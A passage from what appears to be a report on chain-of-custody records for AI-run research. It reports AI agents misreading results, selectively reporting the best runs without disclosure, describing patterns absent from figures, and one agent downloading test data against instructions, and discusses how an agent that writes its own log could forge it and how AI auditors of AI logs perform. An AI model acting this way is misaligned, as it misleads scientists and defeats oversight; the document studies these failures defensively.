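Agents working purely in software also misread results. One of the papers that Jr. AI Scientist tried to improve on was about recognising images that don't belong to any category a model knows. The test program conventionally feeds in familiar and unfamiliar images in separate batches. The coding agent repeatedly wrote methods that adjusted each image's score using the average of its batch, so the scores were influenced by how the test images had been sorted. The runs were real and the numbers were copied correctly, but the apparent improvement in accuracy was false. Miyai and colleagues say that a specialist would have spotted the error at once. They also found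 that the writing agent described patterns that weren't visible in its figures and gave plausible but groundless explanations for why a method worked.

Misleading selection is harder to classify, because each submitted number could be genuine and come from the run the agent said it came from. Alfaqeeh and colleagues describe InnovationEval, a test published in October 2026 by the research organisation Epoch AI, in which agents ran many nearly identical training runs and submitted the best result for each dataset. The agents mentioned this only in passing or not at all, so readers lacked the results of the other runs. Once the evaluators removed the selection that went beyond the rules, little of the claimed improvement was left.

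### Beyond computational research

None of these counts comes from a wet laboratory, where robots handle chemicals or cells, and comparable figures for them are scarce. The closest come from the audit of 26 typed values in a materials laboratory's notebook.

Even in computing, outsiders can seldom do what Alfaqeeh and colleagues did. *Autonomous Research Agents* covers 24 working systems, most of them for computational research. Developers had released the code for 83% of the systems, but the execution traces or random seeds (the starting values that let someone repeat a run exactly) for only 38%. Nine of the 24 were meant to run experiments and act on the results without human help. Seven of these only reran their steps mechanically, and for another the only evidence of a real check was the developers' word. The remaining one, which predates language-model agents, had outside validation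 built into its loop. The survey also mentions ChemCrow, a chemistry agent whose developers found that GPT-4 couldn't reliably tell correct results from flawed ones when it graded the work itself.

The mix of failures could easily be different in a wet laboratory. A crashed program is easy to restart, but a jammed robot can ruin a day's samples. The computing studies suggest that agents fabricate when a run fails or when someone asks for data they don't have, which is a reason to expect more fabrication in a wet laboratory. But many laboratory instruments write their own files, so a missing measurement is easier to notice if someone checks them.

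Most of the wet-laboratory mistakes that researchers have described in detail are misread results, such as the apparent success with sticky DNA in Google's aptamer project. But careful groups caught these mistakes and chose to publish them, so the published cases would not include an invented measurement that nobody noticed.

### Which records would reveal each failure

The table lists each failure with the link in the chain of custody where a checker should look first. The last column lists safeguards that can miss the failure even when they work perfectly.

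| Failure | Link to check | What could reveal it | What could miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented number | Raw file | A signed instrument file, or rerunning the extraction from the stored file | A search for the number anywhere in the files |
| Invented experiment | Instrument run | Run records that the agent can't write or edit | Peer review of the manuscript alone |
| Misattributed number | Extracted number | A source record for each value, or a checker that compares labels | Hashes, signatures and timestamps on the files |
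| Undisclosed selection | Instrument run | An outside log that lists every run before its result is known | An archive of only the published runs |
| Misread result | Published claim | Reanalysis of the raw data, control experiments, or measurement by another method | A complete and accurate audit trail |
| Wrong sample | Sample | An identity test on the material that remains | Every record made after loading |

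## How records and instruments can be tampered with

Many of the false claims in AI-written papers were evident from the logs because the agents had not altered the logs. Anyone determined to deceive would have changed the log as well. Drug inspectors and security researchers have published a good deal about how well records resist such tampering, though most of it concerns human analysts, ordinary laboratory machines and cameras.

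### What inspectors find in drug laboratories

The FDA's *Warning Letter 320-26-64* (2026) describes an October 2025 inspection of Ava Inc., a drug maker in Willowbrook, Illinois. Staff shared a username and password for the liquid chromatographs, which separate a drug into its components to look for impurities. Analysts had administrator rights, which let them modify and delete data. Investigators also found deleted test runs from a gas chromatograph in the recycle bin.

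The audit trail of an infrared spectrometer showed no activity from 23 to 30 September, although the usage log showed that staff had tested drugs on it during that time. An analyst said that the system often crashed, so a malfunction may have caused the gap. Someone reading only the audit trail couldn't have known whether the system had crashed, staff had hidden the tests, or nobody had used the instrument.

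Ava's analysts also ran "trial injections" of samples before the official test. When one trial gave a result outside the permitted range, the analyst ran a second trial, then repeated the test and reported the passing result. Nobody investigated the failure, and the notebook didn't record how the analyst had prepared the failing samples. One of Ava's written procedures required trial injections but excluded them from the raw data. A company that decides which data count as raw can leave failures out of the record without breaking its own rules.

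Ava replied that an employee had deleted files against procedure, and that a software update had let users get around the access restrictions. The FDA found the response inadequate and asked, among other things, how the company would ensure that people who test drugs don't have administrator rights.

Other laboratories have had similar problems. *Data Integrity Problems as Main Topic of an FDA Warning Letter* describes one where all the staff shared an account that could change and delete files. Managers released a batch without reviewing the audit trail for drug tests, a violation that inspectors had already cited in 2017. According to *Audit Trail in the Centre of an FDA Warning Letter*, another company promised in writing in 2016 to install audit trails, but a later inspection found the same failing. An older letter, quoted by the compliance company Ofni Systems, describes a folder named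 "Test" that had no audit trail. Someone had deleted files from it, and the firm could not establish what the tests were, who ran them or when the files were deleted.

None of this took technical skill, because the people involved had legitimate access and more rights than their jobs required, and nobody was reading the audit trail. Some of the tampering didn't involve changing a record. RAPS's *FDA cites drugmakers and testing lab* reports that after a sample failed a sterility test, one laboratory repeated the test on a fraction of the original amount.

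### Flaws in laboratory equipment

Outsiders need access to an instrument before they can tamper with it, and authorities have publicized several security flaws that could provide it. In April 2023, the FDA's *Illumina Cybersecurity Vulnerability Affecting the Universal Copy Service Software May Present Risks* warned laboratories about a flaw in the software on a wide range of Illumina DNA sequencers. An unauthorized user could have taken control of a machine remotely and made it give incorrect results, altered results or no results. *Illumina Universal Copy Service*, an advisory from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, gave the flaw the maximum severity score of 10. Illumina had reported the flaw to CISA and issued a patch. The FDA classed the company's actions as a recall and said that neither it nor Illumina had received any report of an attack.

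An intruder with full control of the instrument's computer could also alter a result before any software signed it, and the signature on the altered result would be valid.

The security company Eclypsium later examined one of the same models, the iSeq 100. Eclypsium's *Genetic Engineering Meets Reverse Engineering* reports that the machine ran a 2016 edition of Windows on firmware from April 2018 that had known weaknesses. Firmware is the first code to run when a machine starts, and everything that loads afterwards depends on it. The usual protections against rewriting the firmware were off, and so was the check that would have detected a change. The Hacker News (2025), a security news site unrelated to the Hacker News forum, reported that Illumina had released a fix. The Record's *DNA sequencer company notifying customers of vulnerabilities in popular device* adds that an intruder would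 first need access to the laboratory's network.

Eclypsium, which sells products for checking firmware, had seen no attack on the iSeq 100's firmware. It also pointed out that faking a result requires knowledge of genomics that disabling the machine does not. This suggests that a criminal is more likely to disable a sequencer for ransom than to forge its data. An AI agent that runs the sequencer every day would already have that knowledge, so the difficulty of forging data is less of a safeguard against it.

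Illumina's security also led to a whistleblower lawsuit by Erica Lenore, a former director at the company. In July 2025, Illumina agreed to pay $9.8 million to settle it. The Justice Department's *Illumina Inc. to Pay $9.8M to Resolve False Claims Act Allegations* says the settlement resolves allegations that between 2016 and 2023 the company knowingly sold federal agencies sequencers without an adequate security program. No court found Illumina liable.

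*Highlighting Vulnerabilities in a Genomics Biocybersecurity Lab* describes a laboratory built to test for security flaws. Researchers there planned possible attacks and tried the first steps of one on a DNA sequencer, but found nothing they could exploit.

### Why old software stays in use

A sequencer or spectrometer can keep working long after its computer is out of date, and its control program may not run on anything newer. Heyd and Halili had to keep Windows XP for their PCR machine for this reason. Eclypsium also blames the way companies build instruments. A sequencer maker specializes in sequencing and buys the computer from outside. In this case, the computer was built around a motherboard from IEI. Eclypsium thinks similar problems are likely in other medical and industrial devices that use IEI's boards.

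Updates are also a nuisance in regulated laboratories, which have to show that their systems work as intended. Ava blamed an update for loosening its access controls and said it had switched off automatic updates. This is understandable, but it will tend to leave the laboratory with more unpatched flaws.

Even laboratories that install every update may get security fixes late. CERT@VDE, a German body that coordinates security notices for industrial manufacturers, lists eight notices for Mettler Toledo's laboratory products between March and October 2026. One update in July included Windows patches only up to March, for the 2016, 2019 and 2021 editions of Windows. A June notice listed four unfixed flaws in LabX, which manages balances and other instruments. A new version had fixed three of them by September. In late October the company urged users of one of its image servers to upgrade because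 of PHP2Shell, a pair of flaws in the programming language PHP.

CISA's *Eppendorf BioFlo 320* (2026) describes a flaw at another link in the chain of custody, a bioreactor used to grow cells under controlled conditions. A password built into its remote-access feature could have given an outsider full control of the machine and its data. The feature was off by default, and Eppendorf has released an update that removes it. CISA knew of no attacks.

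According to NIST's *CVE-2026-28510 Detail* (2026), someone who already had a user's password for the electronic notebook eLabFTW could sometimes get past the second security check at login. Version 5.4.2 fixed this weakness. Such an intrusion would be a problem for custody because the notebook would attribute the intruder's entries to the account's owner.

SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability Exposes Industrial Robot Fleets to Hacking* describes a flaw in the software of Universal Robots' robot arms that could have let an attacker on the same network take over the controller. The company has patched the flaw. The article is about factories, but a laboratory that uses such an arm to move samples would face the same risk.

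No advisory described here reports that anyone used one of these flaws to alter a scientific result. This is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because the equipment is not good at detecting tampering. The iSeq 100, for example, had no way to detect a change to its own firmware.

### Cameras that sign photographs

Few laboratory instruments sign their data with their own keys, so there is little history of people trying to defeat such signatures. Camera makers have sold signing systems for much longer. Canon's Original Data Security system signed each picture so that a court or news agency could check that nobody had altered it. IPA, a Japanese government agency that certifies the security of products, lists an October 2007 certification for the system as used with one of Canon's professional cameras (IPA, 2007).

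The Russian company ElcomSoft extracted signing keys from Canon cameras and used them to sign altered pictures. ElcomSoft's *Canon Original Data Security System Compromised* (2010) reports that Canon's own verification kit accepted the fakes as original. About six months later, ElcomSoft announced a similar break of Nikon's system, which it blamed on how the camera handled its key. Even if the signature scheme was mathematically sound, anyone with the key could sign an altered picture.

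Nikon's second attempt was firmware, released on 27 August 2025, that let its Z6 III camera sign pictures under the standard of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. Nikon confirmed a fault on 4 September and suspended the service. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) reports that the photographer Adam Horshack, who had found the fault, later got his own camera to put a genuine signature on an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an airliner. He didn't need to extract the camera's signing key.

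The laboratory equivalent would be a real instrument signing a file that didn't come from its detector. *Signing Right Away* (2025) explains that a signature can't show whether the pixels the signing software received came from the camera's sensor. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) similarly says that secure hardware has to account for its inputs as well as protect its key, and describes this as especially hard on ordinary PCs where the user has administrator access. Many laboratory instruments are controlled from PCs like these, and Ava's analysts had administrator access.

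Some camera makers now check the input too. Sony's Camera Authenticity Solution can verify that the camera photographed a three-dimensional subject and not a picture on a screen. There is no equally simple test for whether a spectrometer is measuring the right sample.

### Withdrawing a key

When a key or a device can no longer be trusted, the issuer can revoke the certificate stating that the key belongs to that device. Nikon revoked the certificate of every camera that had received one. But revocation works only if the people checking signatures look for it, and PetaPixel found that the available tools did not do so by default. When Horshack forced a revocation check, his pictures correctly failed it.

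Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) report in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* that more than six months after Nikon revoked the certificate, Adobe's checking tool still accepted the signature on an AI image from Horshack's camera. Another tool rejected it, but neither showed that the certificate had been revoked. The C2PA standard makes checking for revocation optional out of concern for users' privacy. Golaszewski and colleagues argue that a published list of revoked certificates would protect privacy better than the method the standard allows. Nikon's signing service was still disabled in August 2026, according to Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Image Space is no more* (2026).

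Golaszewski and colleagues found several other weaknesses that would matter in a laboratory:

- The signed data contain no reference to the trusted timestamp, so somebody can replace the timestamp without detection.
- The standard lets a device leave some information outside the signature. Google's Pixel 10 Pro phone does this with location, and the researchers changed a picture's location without the checking tool noticing. A sample's label would be just as exposed if an instrument left it outside the signature.
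- Signatures can stop validating as certificates expire. A file from a pilot project of Arizona's Secretary of State passed in January 2025 and failed a year later, though nobody had changed it.
- The program that certifies C2PA products relies largely on what companies report about themselves and doesn't examine their source code.

The expiry problem looks the most awkward for science. The German Research Foundation normally expects institutions to keep research data for ten years, so a signature that expires after one year is of little use for the remaining nine. C2PA adopted some of the researchers' suggestions in its January 2026 version, but they say the April version addressed none of their remaining concerns. They still call the standard promising, but advise against relying on it yet for legal evidence or journalism.

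### Agents that can write to the log

A log is good evidence about an experiment when whoever ran it couldn't rewrite the log. If an AI agent can write to both the data and the log, it can make a false number and a false log entry match, so comparing them shows only that the agent was consistent. A hash chain doesn't solve this unless an outsider holds an earlier hash from the chain.

Clinical Pathways' *FDA Warning Letter to Sponsor* (2025) describes a November 2024 letter about a clinical trial in which someone had deleted electronic assessments of patients together with their audit trails. The assessments measured the trial's primary and secondary outcomes. An audit trail offers little protection against deletion if the same action can delete both the trail and the data.

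Regulators deal with this by separating people's roles. One of the companies with a shared login replied that it would give administrator rights only to IT personnel outside the quality unit. Systems for AI agents separate access less consistently. Google's VERID test kept the sealed reference samples out of the agent's reach. In K-Dense BYOK, the application keeps the log, but the agent runs with the researcher's own permissions. In Tokyo, the agent that made the measurements also kept the log.

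Commercial robots are beginning to offer some of this. Opentrons (2026) announced software for its Flex laboratory robot with signed audit trails and role-based access, which limits each user to certain actions. The company planned to demonstrate the software by having an authorized user log in and start a protocol. It has also announced a workflow with the automation company HighRes in which AI agents interact directly. Role-based access will help there only if each agent has its own role and doesn't use a scientist's login.

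Logs that agents write themselves have still helped catch false claims, but that could easily change, because a more careful agent would leave fewer contradictions whether or not it was honest.

### Raising the cost and leaving traces

People who defend these tools can accept most of the failures above. They would say that any seal can be broken, and that a record only has to make cheating harder than honest work and leave traces when somebody cheats anyway.

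Ava's case supports the claim that tampering leaves traces. The spectrometer's audit trail was blank for a week, but a separate usage log had entries for that week. Deleted runs were still in the recycle bin. Another log showed that the chromatograph had run samples from the trial position over almost two years. To hide all this, someone would have had to find and alter several records that different systems had made for different purposes. However, investigators had to be on the premises to put these records together, and nobody can count the laboratories that left no traces. Where the "Test" folder had no audit trail, even the company couldn't reconstruct what had happened.

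The cost of extracting a key is a weaker deterrent for laboratories than for cameras. *The Birthmark Standard* (2026), a proposal for authenticating photographs, estimates that extracting a key from a modern secure chip costs about $100,000 per device. This would make it too expensive to forge pictures from thousands of cameras, though *The Birthmark Standard* concedes that a government might pay that much for one important target. A dishonest laboratory might also need only one key, because a single instrument may produce every measurement in a paper. Extracting that key would still cost far more than typing a false number, which would probably deter most people whose reward is a publication but might not deter a company with a drug to sell.

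Tampering is also hardest to trace when it is done with a stolen key. ElcomSoft's chief executive, Vladimir Katalov, asked how anyone could know that others "haven't been doing this for years", and Canon's verification kit could not have revealed earlier forgeries, because it accepted forged and genuine pictures alike. Revoking the key stops future checks from accepting the forgeries, provided the verification tools look for revoked keys, but it also discredits the genuine files. Nikon had to tell its first customers that they could no longer use the credentials on their pictures as proof. A laboratory that revoked an instrument's key would discredit years of sound results in the same way, unless outside timestamps showed which files the instrument had signed before the trouble began. Timestamps wouldn't have helped Nikon's customers, because the firmware had the fault from the day it was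 released.

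## What custody costs, and who reads the records

Timestamps from outside parties, raw-data archives and lists of revoked keys all take money and staff. The tools are often cheap, as with Wortner's sensor box and Li's reruns of economists' code. Most of the expense comes from training people to use them, proving to a regulator that they work, and finding someone to read what they record.

### Notebooks and storage

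The University of Edinburgh charges its researchers £95 a year for a licence to RSpace, one of the notebooks that Penkov and Shen examined. A laboratory of ten people would pay £950 a year, which is small next to the price of most instruments. Elsewhere the price per person depends heavily on how many people join. *Electronic Lab Notebooks at LSI*, from the University of British Columbia's Life Sciences Institute, lists an annual cost of C$360 per user for a server with 50 seats and C$106 for one with 500. A ten-person group that had to take the 50-seat server alone would pay about C$1,800 per person. The University of Rochester provides a notebook called LabArchives free to all its researchers.

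Cost used to be one of the main objections to electronic lab notebooks. In an academic survey reported in *Electronic lab notebooks* (2017), 93% of 169 responses listed running costs as a barrier and 80% listed difficulty capturing some kinds of information. Harvard's recent experience suggests that a low price isn't enough to get people to use them. The university bought a licence for one, RSpace, in 2020, and in July 2025 a group of librarians and computing staff began a pilot to find out why so few people used it. In *RSpace Support Group Pilot Summary Report*, Chesson, Goldman and colleagues (2026) blame poor documentation, little training and confusion over which office was responsible. Before the pilot, setting up new users was a minor part of one employee's job.

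Chesson and colleagues sent a survey to 754 people and got 15 complete replies. Most of the faculty who replied used no electronic notebook, and only one respondent was an active RSpace user. A 2% response rate is too low to show how many Harvard laboratories use such software, though it suggests that the subject isn't pressing for most of them. The pilot's staff also had an interest in concluding that the university needed more support staff. But scientists also told the staff in conversation that they struggled to organize their notebooks and find things in them, and had no time for long training.

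Storage costs vary far more. The 21,600 one-second records from the Tokyo experiment would fit on almost any memory stick, but large facilities produce data on another scale. Suppose a facility's detectors produce 10 terabytes a day. If it keeps everything for ten years, the German Research Foundation's normal period, and holds a second copy in case the first fails, it will eventually be storing

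10 × 365 × 10 × 2 = 73,000 terabytes

Each dollar in the yearly price of storing a terabyte would then add $73,000 to the annual bill. Keeping only the SHA-256 hashes would cost almost nothing, but nobody could reanalyse the data from them. If the data came in one-gigabyte files, the hashes of all 36.5 million files would take up little more than a gigabyte.

### The price of Part 11

Drug companies have complained most about the cost of making their software comply with Part 11, the FDA's rule on electronic records. Martin's *Part 11 Moves the Focus of Regulatory Compliance Beyond the Manufacturing Operation* cites research by AMR Research in which manufacturers expected to spend between $100 million and $250 million each. Some thought compliance would cost more than preparing their computers for the year 2000. Pharma Manufacturing's *21 CFR Part 11 Compliance Roadmap* (2013) cites analysts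 who put the cost at $5 million to $400 million, depending on the company's size and the state of its systems.

The government's estimate is far lower. FDA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission for Office of Management and Budget Review* (2011) allows 20 hours for each of four sections of the rule. An organization subject to all four would need 80 hours, or two working weeks, plus an hour to certify its electronic signatures. The record-keeping total for all organizations was 280,000 hours. One commenter objected that the estimate was far too low because a large company might have several thousand systems, each with its own written procedures. The agency replied that its figure was an average over large and small firms. FDA (2020) renewed the estimate and still assumed 4,500 respondents.

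At $100 an hour, 80 hours of work would cost $8,000, and even the lowest of the analysts' estimates is more than 600 times that. The estimates cover different things. The FDA's covers writing procedures, validating systems and certifying signatures, and assumes no capital or running costs. Martin's includes fixing old systems, which had no exemption when he wrote. Companies that wanted relief from the rule also had a reason to quote high numbers. None of these figures is a record of what a company spent.

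A basic audit trail didn't have to be expensive, even in 2003. Greene (2003), in *Implementation of a low-cost Interim 21CFR11 compliance solution for laboratory environments*, described a stopgap at the biotechnology company Alkermes, where commercial products had seemed "expensive and cumbersome" to install and validate. The system provided access security, backups, and an automatic log of who created, changed or deleted each record and when. It didn't meet every requirement of Part 11, but Greene considered its level of compliance acceptable and its cost extremely low.

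### How the FDA cut back its rule

Pink Sheet's *Electronic Signature Rule Costs Offset By Efficiencies, FDA Tells PhRMA* reported that the FDA at first told PhRMA, the drug industry's main trade group, that the benefits of trustworthy electronic records would significantly offset the costs. But Pharma Manufacturing's *The Paperless Chase* (2003) reported that companies increasingly saw Part 11 as "another $100 million headache", even though they had asked for rules on electronic records.

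Later that year the FDA gave way on much of it. Its *Part 11, Electronic Records; Electronic Signatures* (2003) lists three concerns about how people were interpreting the rule. Some interpretations would needlessly restrict the electronic technology the agency had meant to encourage, raise costs well beyond what it had expected when it wrote the rule, and discourage innovation "without providing a significant public health benefit".

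The agency responded by applying Part 11 to fewer records. A company that printed its records and relied on the paper would generally fall outside the rule, and systems already running before 20 August 1997 could be exempt under certain conditions. For the remaining records, the FDA said it didn't intend to enforce Part 11's own requirements for validation, audit trails, retention and copying. It would still enforce the requirements for access limits, device checks, checks on the order of steps, staff training and signatures.

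That division works poorly for an AI-run laboratory. Most of the controls the FDA kept limit who may use a system. The ones it relaxed include the audit trail, which shows what an authorized user did, and an AI agent running an instrument is an authorized user. Relaxing these controls mattered less in practice than it might have, because the older manufacturing and laboratory rules still applied. More than twenty years later, the FDA could still cite Ava for deleted test runs and analysts with administrator rights.

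The FDA expected to revise Part 11 and scheduled a public meeting for June 2004, then cancelled it because of Ronald Reagan's funeral. That September the Industry Coalition on 21 CFR Part 11 (2004), which represented 13 trade associations, asked the FDA to revoke the rule. It complained that companies had to keep obsolete systems running just to satisfy inspectors, and that the rule slowed the adoption of new technologies by describing particular ones. It also argued that a 1998 law on electronic paperwork had made most of Part 11 unnecessary.

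FDA kept Part 11, including its audit-trail clause. The arrangement in the 2003 guidance was meant to last only until the agency rewrote the rule, but FDA's website still listed the guidance as final in July 2026, 23 years later. Anyone drafting a custody rule for AI-run laboratories should probably expect similar complaints. If the rule costs far more than its drafters predicted, its most useful parts may go unenforced.

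### RAND's logs for biological design

Berke and colleagues, writing for the research institute RAND, think technology is no longer the main difficulty. In June they proposed that different AI programs for designing biological sequences keep the same kind of provenance record and sign it with a key tied to the hardware. A company that makes DNA to order can't easily tell whether a customer designed a sequence for a safe or harmful purpose, and the usual documentation is easy to alter and differs from one design program to the next.

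Berke and colleagues think the necessary parts, such as hash chains, hardware attestation and transparency logs, are mature because other fields already use them. They think three other obstacles are more serious. No governance structure exists to operate the shared infrastructure. A requirement to keep such logs would burden some researchers much more than others. And institutions have little capacity to review the logs and act on what they find. Berke and colleagues therefore want policymakers to commission a governance plan before anyone invests further in the technology. They also want DNA makers to try accepting the logs voluntarily.

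This proposal is for design software, and its technical optimism doesn't transfer very well to laboratory instruments. A designed sequence is digital from the start, but an instrument has to turn something physical into a file, and Nikon's signed picture of a pug flying an airliner shows that things can go wrong before the file is signed. The three obstacles transfer better. Harvard's pilot had a small version of the first when nobody could settle which office should own the notebook service in the long run.

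### Whether AI can check AI

The third obstacle, reviewing the logs, gets worse when agents write them, because agents can make an entry every second and people can't read that fast. An obvious response is to have other AI models read the logs.

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested how much an AI auditor needs to see. They studied two systems that carry out machine-learning research, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, and looked for four methodological flaws, including choosing a result after seeing the test scores. In each trial for this flaw, a system chose one of five candidate projects as the best. When the researchers reversed the test scores, so that the candidate with the worst training results appeared to do best on the test, The AI Scientist v2 chose that candidate 49% of the time. It never chose that candidate with the original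 scores. Someone who read only the finished paper would not know about the other four candidates.

Luo and colleagues then assembled 200 projects for each flaw, inserting the rare flaws by hand, and asked a language model to find the flawed projects. Half the projects were flawed, so guessing would be right half the time.

| Flaw | Accuracy with the paper alone | Accuracy with logs and code | Sound projects wrongly flagged, with logs and code |
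|---|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable benchmark | 57.5% | 72.5% | 42% |
| Test data used in training | 45.5% | 80.0% | 22% |
| Misused metric | 49.0% | 73.5% | 29% |
| Result chosen after testing | 53.5% | 70.0% | 27% |
| Overall | 51.4% | 74.0% | 30% |

With only the paper, the auditor did about as well as chance. Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require complete logs and code with every AI-generated manuscript, and the results in the table are a good reason to do so.

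The evidence for leaving the audit to a machine is weaker. With logs and code, the auditor caught 78.3% of the flawed projects and wrongly flagged 30% of the sound ones. If a journal received 1,000 papers and 100 were flawed, the auditor would correctly flag about 78 and wrongly flag 270. Fewer than one warning in four would be right, and someone would have to check all 348. The auditor was a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is now old, and current models would presumably do better. Luo and colleagues also caution that their methods may miss misuse that doesn't show up in the logs.

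### DiscoveryAgent's planted errors

Even a better auditor has to find the relevant part of the log. *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) describes a Stanford-led system that analyses data in rounds. After every step, the system saves a checkpoint containing the agents' conversations, the interim report and the matching version of the code. A separate audit agent can search these checkpoints to find where a claim came from. By default, the audit agent can read the checkpoints but not change them.

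Queen and colleagues took 50 claims from the system's report on classifying stars and falsified 25 of them, for instance by inflating a result or deleting a caveat. They did this five times with different selections. An auditor running on GPT-5.6 Sol then marked each claim as supported, misrepresented or uncertain. They scored it with

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

where precision is the share of its accusations that were right and recall is the share of false claims it caught. An auditor that accused 25 claims, 24 of them correctly, would score 0.96. With the full record, the auditor averaged 0.965. With only the report, it averaged 0.268.

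The second figure, 0.268, probably understates the report-only auditor's competence. Flagging all 50 claims as false would have scored 0.67, with perfect recall and a precision of one half. A score as low as 0.268 means the auditor left most of the false claims unflagged, and an answer of "uncertain" counted as a miss. Declining to flag a claim without evidence is reasonable, but it lets the false claims through.

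Queen and colleagues repeated the test with the records of two other systems and found that auditors did worse, because the evidence was present but hard to find. Only three of the six auditors who examined the record of Kosmos, a commercial AI scientist, noticed that a report had raised a figure for data coverage from 44.3% to 58.7%. The relevant summary pointed to another file that held the true value. All three auditors who examined the record of an ordinary coding agent missed the removal of a warning that the agent had used the same data to choose its model and to evaluate it. The evidence was scattered across separate experiments. A laboratory could satisfy a rule that requires complete logs and still leave an auditor unable to use them.

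In a second experiment, Queen and colleagues inserted 36 errors into an AI-written paper and gave eight machine-learning researchers an hour each to find them. Four researchers had only the paper and the code, and they found an average of 0.25 inserted errors each. The other four also had the checkpoints and an audit agent, and they found an average of 3.50, which the paper's abstract presents as 14 times as many. But the first group was not allowed to use any AI tools, so the experiment can't separate the value of the records from the value of having an AI to search them. The groups were also very small, and even the better-equipped researchers found only about a tenth of the errors on average.

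The audit agents were most convincing when they found mistakes nobody had planted. During a project on predicting the effects of protein mutations, DiscoveryAgent downloaded the test data despite instructions not to. An audit agent traced the download to a particular round. The researchers returned to the checkpoint before that round, tightened the restrictions and continued without discarding the earlier work.

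In the planted-error tests, however, the errors were in the report and the log was accurate. An agent that could edit its log would be much harder to audit. DiscoveryAgent also works only on computers, so its auditors have never had to catch physical errors such as a mislabelled bottle. Queen and colleagues describe the system as expensive to run.

### When the auditor makes the same mistake

An auditor built from the same kind of model as the agent it checks may find the same bad reasoning persuasive. In an interview with Scientific American, the psychologist Molly Crockett compares science that relies heavily on AI to a single-crop farm, which is very efficient but can lose its whole harvest to one pest. Crockett's concern covers AI tools that evaluate research as well as those that produce it, and would remain even if the models stopped hallucinating.

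Two auditors who each miss a tenth of all errors will together miss only a hundredth, provided their misses are unrelated. But if they miss the same errors because they learned from similar data, the second auditor catches nothing more, and the second signature gives false reassurance.

Crockett offers an analogy but no measurements, and the published tests can't supply them because they use planted false claims, which contradict the log. If the model that did the work and the model auditing it both consider an error sound, the report and the log will agree. As a precaution, Queen and colleagues used OpenAI's models as auditors because Anthropic's had written the false claims. A Claude judge was the most lenient towards Anthropic's agents, which is consistent with Crockett's worry, but the sample was too small to settle the question.

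There is some evidence on the other side, though it comes from a project that a biologist was steering closely. DiscoveryAgent once sorted genes into families by the first letters of their names, which put every gene beginning with "CD" together and made the result biologically meaningless. A later audit caught the error. Checks that use no language model, such as rerunning a notebook's plugin on the original file, avoid the problem, but they can only check numbers.

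Human auditors are the obvious alternative, and one psychology project has published some of its costs. *Raising the value of research studies in psychological science* reports that the project spent roughly €7,000 of a €43,000 grant, about a sixth, on a software developer and three research auditors. The grant covered only part of the project's cost, and volunteers and the researchers' institutions contributed the rest.

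### Who would pay

A custody rule would affect drug companies least. They already employ quality units, keep audit trails for inspectors and can cover the cost from sales. Their main new expense would be reviewing what agents write, and they have a strong motive to do that properly because the FDA can withhold approval of their next drug.

Storage would probably be the largest custody cost at a national facility. The facility has computing staff and public funding, and it can spread the cost over many visiting groups. But visitors publish their results elsewhere, so the facility may hold the raw file and the logs while another institution is responsible for the published claim. Each could reasonably expect the other to pay for an audit.

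For a small university group, finding time is a bigger problem than paying for licences. Nobody in a group of six is independent of the experiment, so nobody can act as a quality unit, and maintaining the records usually takes a student away from research. Berke and colleagues expect this uneven burden. A uniform requirement would weigh most heavily, per person, on small groups, much as British Columbia's price list charges the smallest users the most per head. It might also push small groups to buy measurements from commercial laboratories, which would improve custody in some cases but make it harder for the groups to try anything those laboratories don't offer.

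### Matching the rules to the stakes

Many people conclude that requirements should depend on what could happen if a result is wrong. The drug industry made this argument in its 2004 petition, citing White House budget office procedures that call for security in proportion to the sensitivity of a transaction. Absolute security would be "prohibitively expensive if possible", according to those procedures. The FDA had already moved in this direction in its 2003 guidance, where it told companies to base validation and audit trails on a documented assessment of the risk to product quality, safety and the integrity of records. It gave the example of a word processor used only to write procedures, which wouldn't need validating.

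Most laboratory results have low stakes. If an agent misreports how fast a yeast strain grows, the few people who try to build on the result will probably waste some work. But patients may be harmed if it misreports the purity of an injectable drug and nobody repeats the test in time. Spending the same amount on both records would be hard to defend, especially when the money for the yeast record comes out of a research grant.

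But the same reasoning can also call for stricter rules. In its guidance, the FDA calls audit trails particularly appropriate where users routinely create, modify or delete regulated records, and an AI agent's routine work largely fits that description. The budget office procedures rated dealings with regulated companies as low-risk partly because the agency knows those companies and can punish them, a relationship no agency has with most university laboratories.

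Stakes can also change after the experiment. A screening result may look unimportant until a company spends years developing a drug from it, and by then a laboratory that didn't keep the raw file can't produce it. Matching effort to the stakes therefore makes much more sense for reading records than for making them. A reviewer can wait to see which claims matter and then read the logs behind them, provided the laboratory kept those logs.

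Somebody also has to decide how high the stakes are, and laboratories have a reason to rate their own results as low-risk. Ava's rules, for example, left its trial injections out of the raw data. Under the FDA's approach, a company assesses the risk itself but has to write down its reasons so that an inspector can disagree with them.
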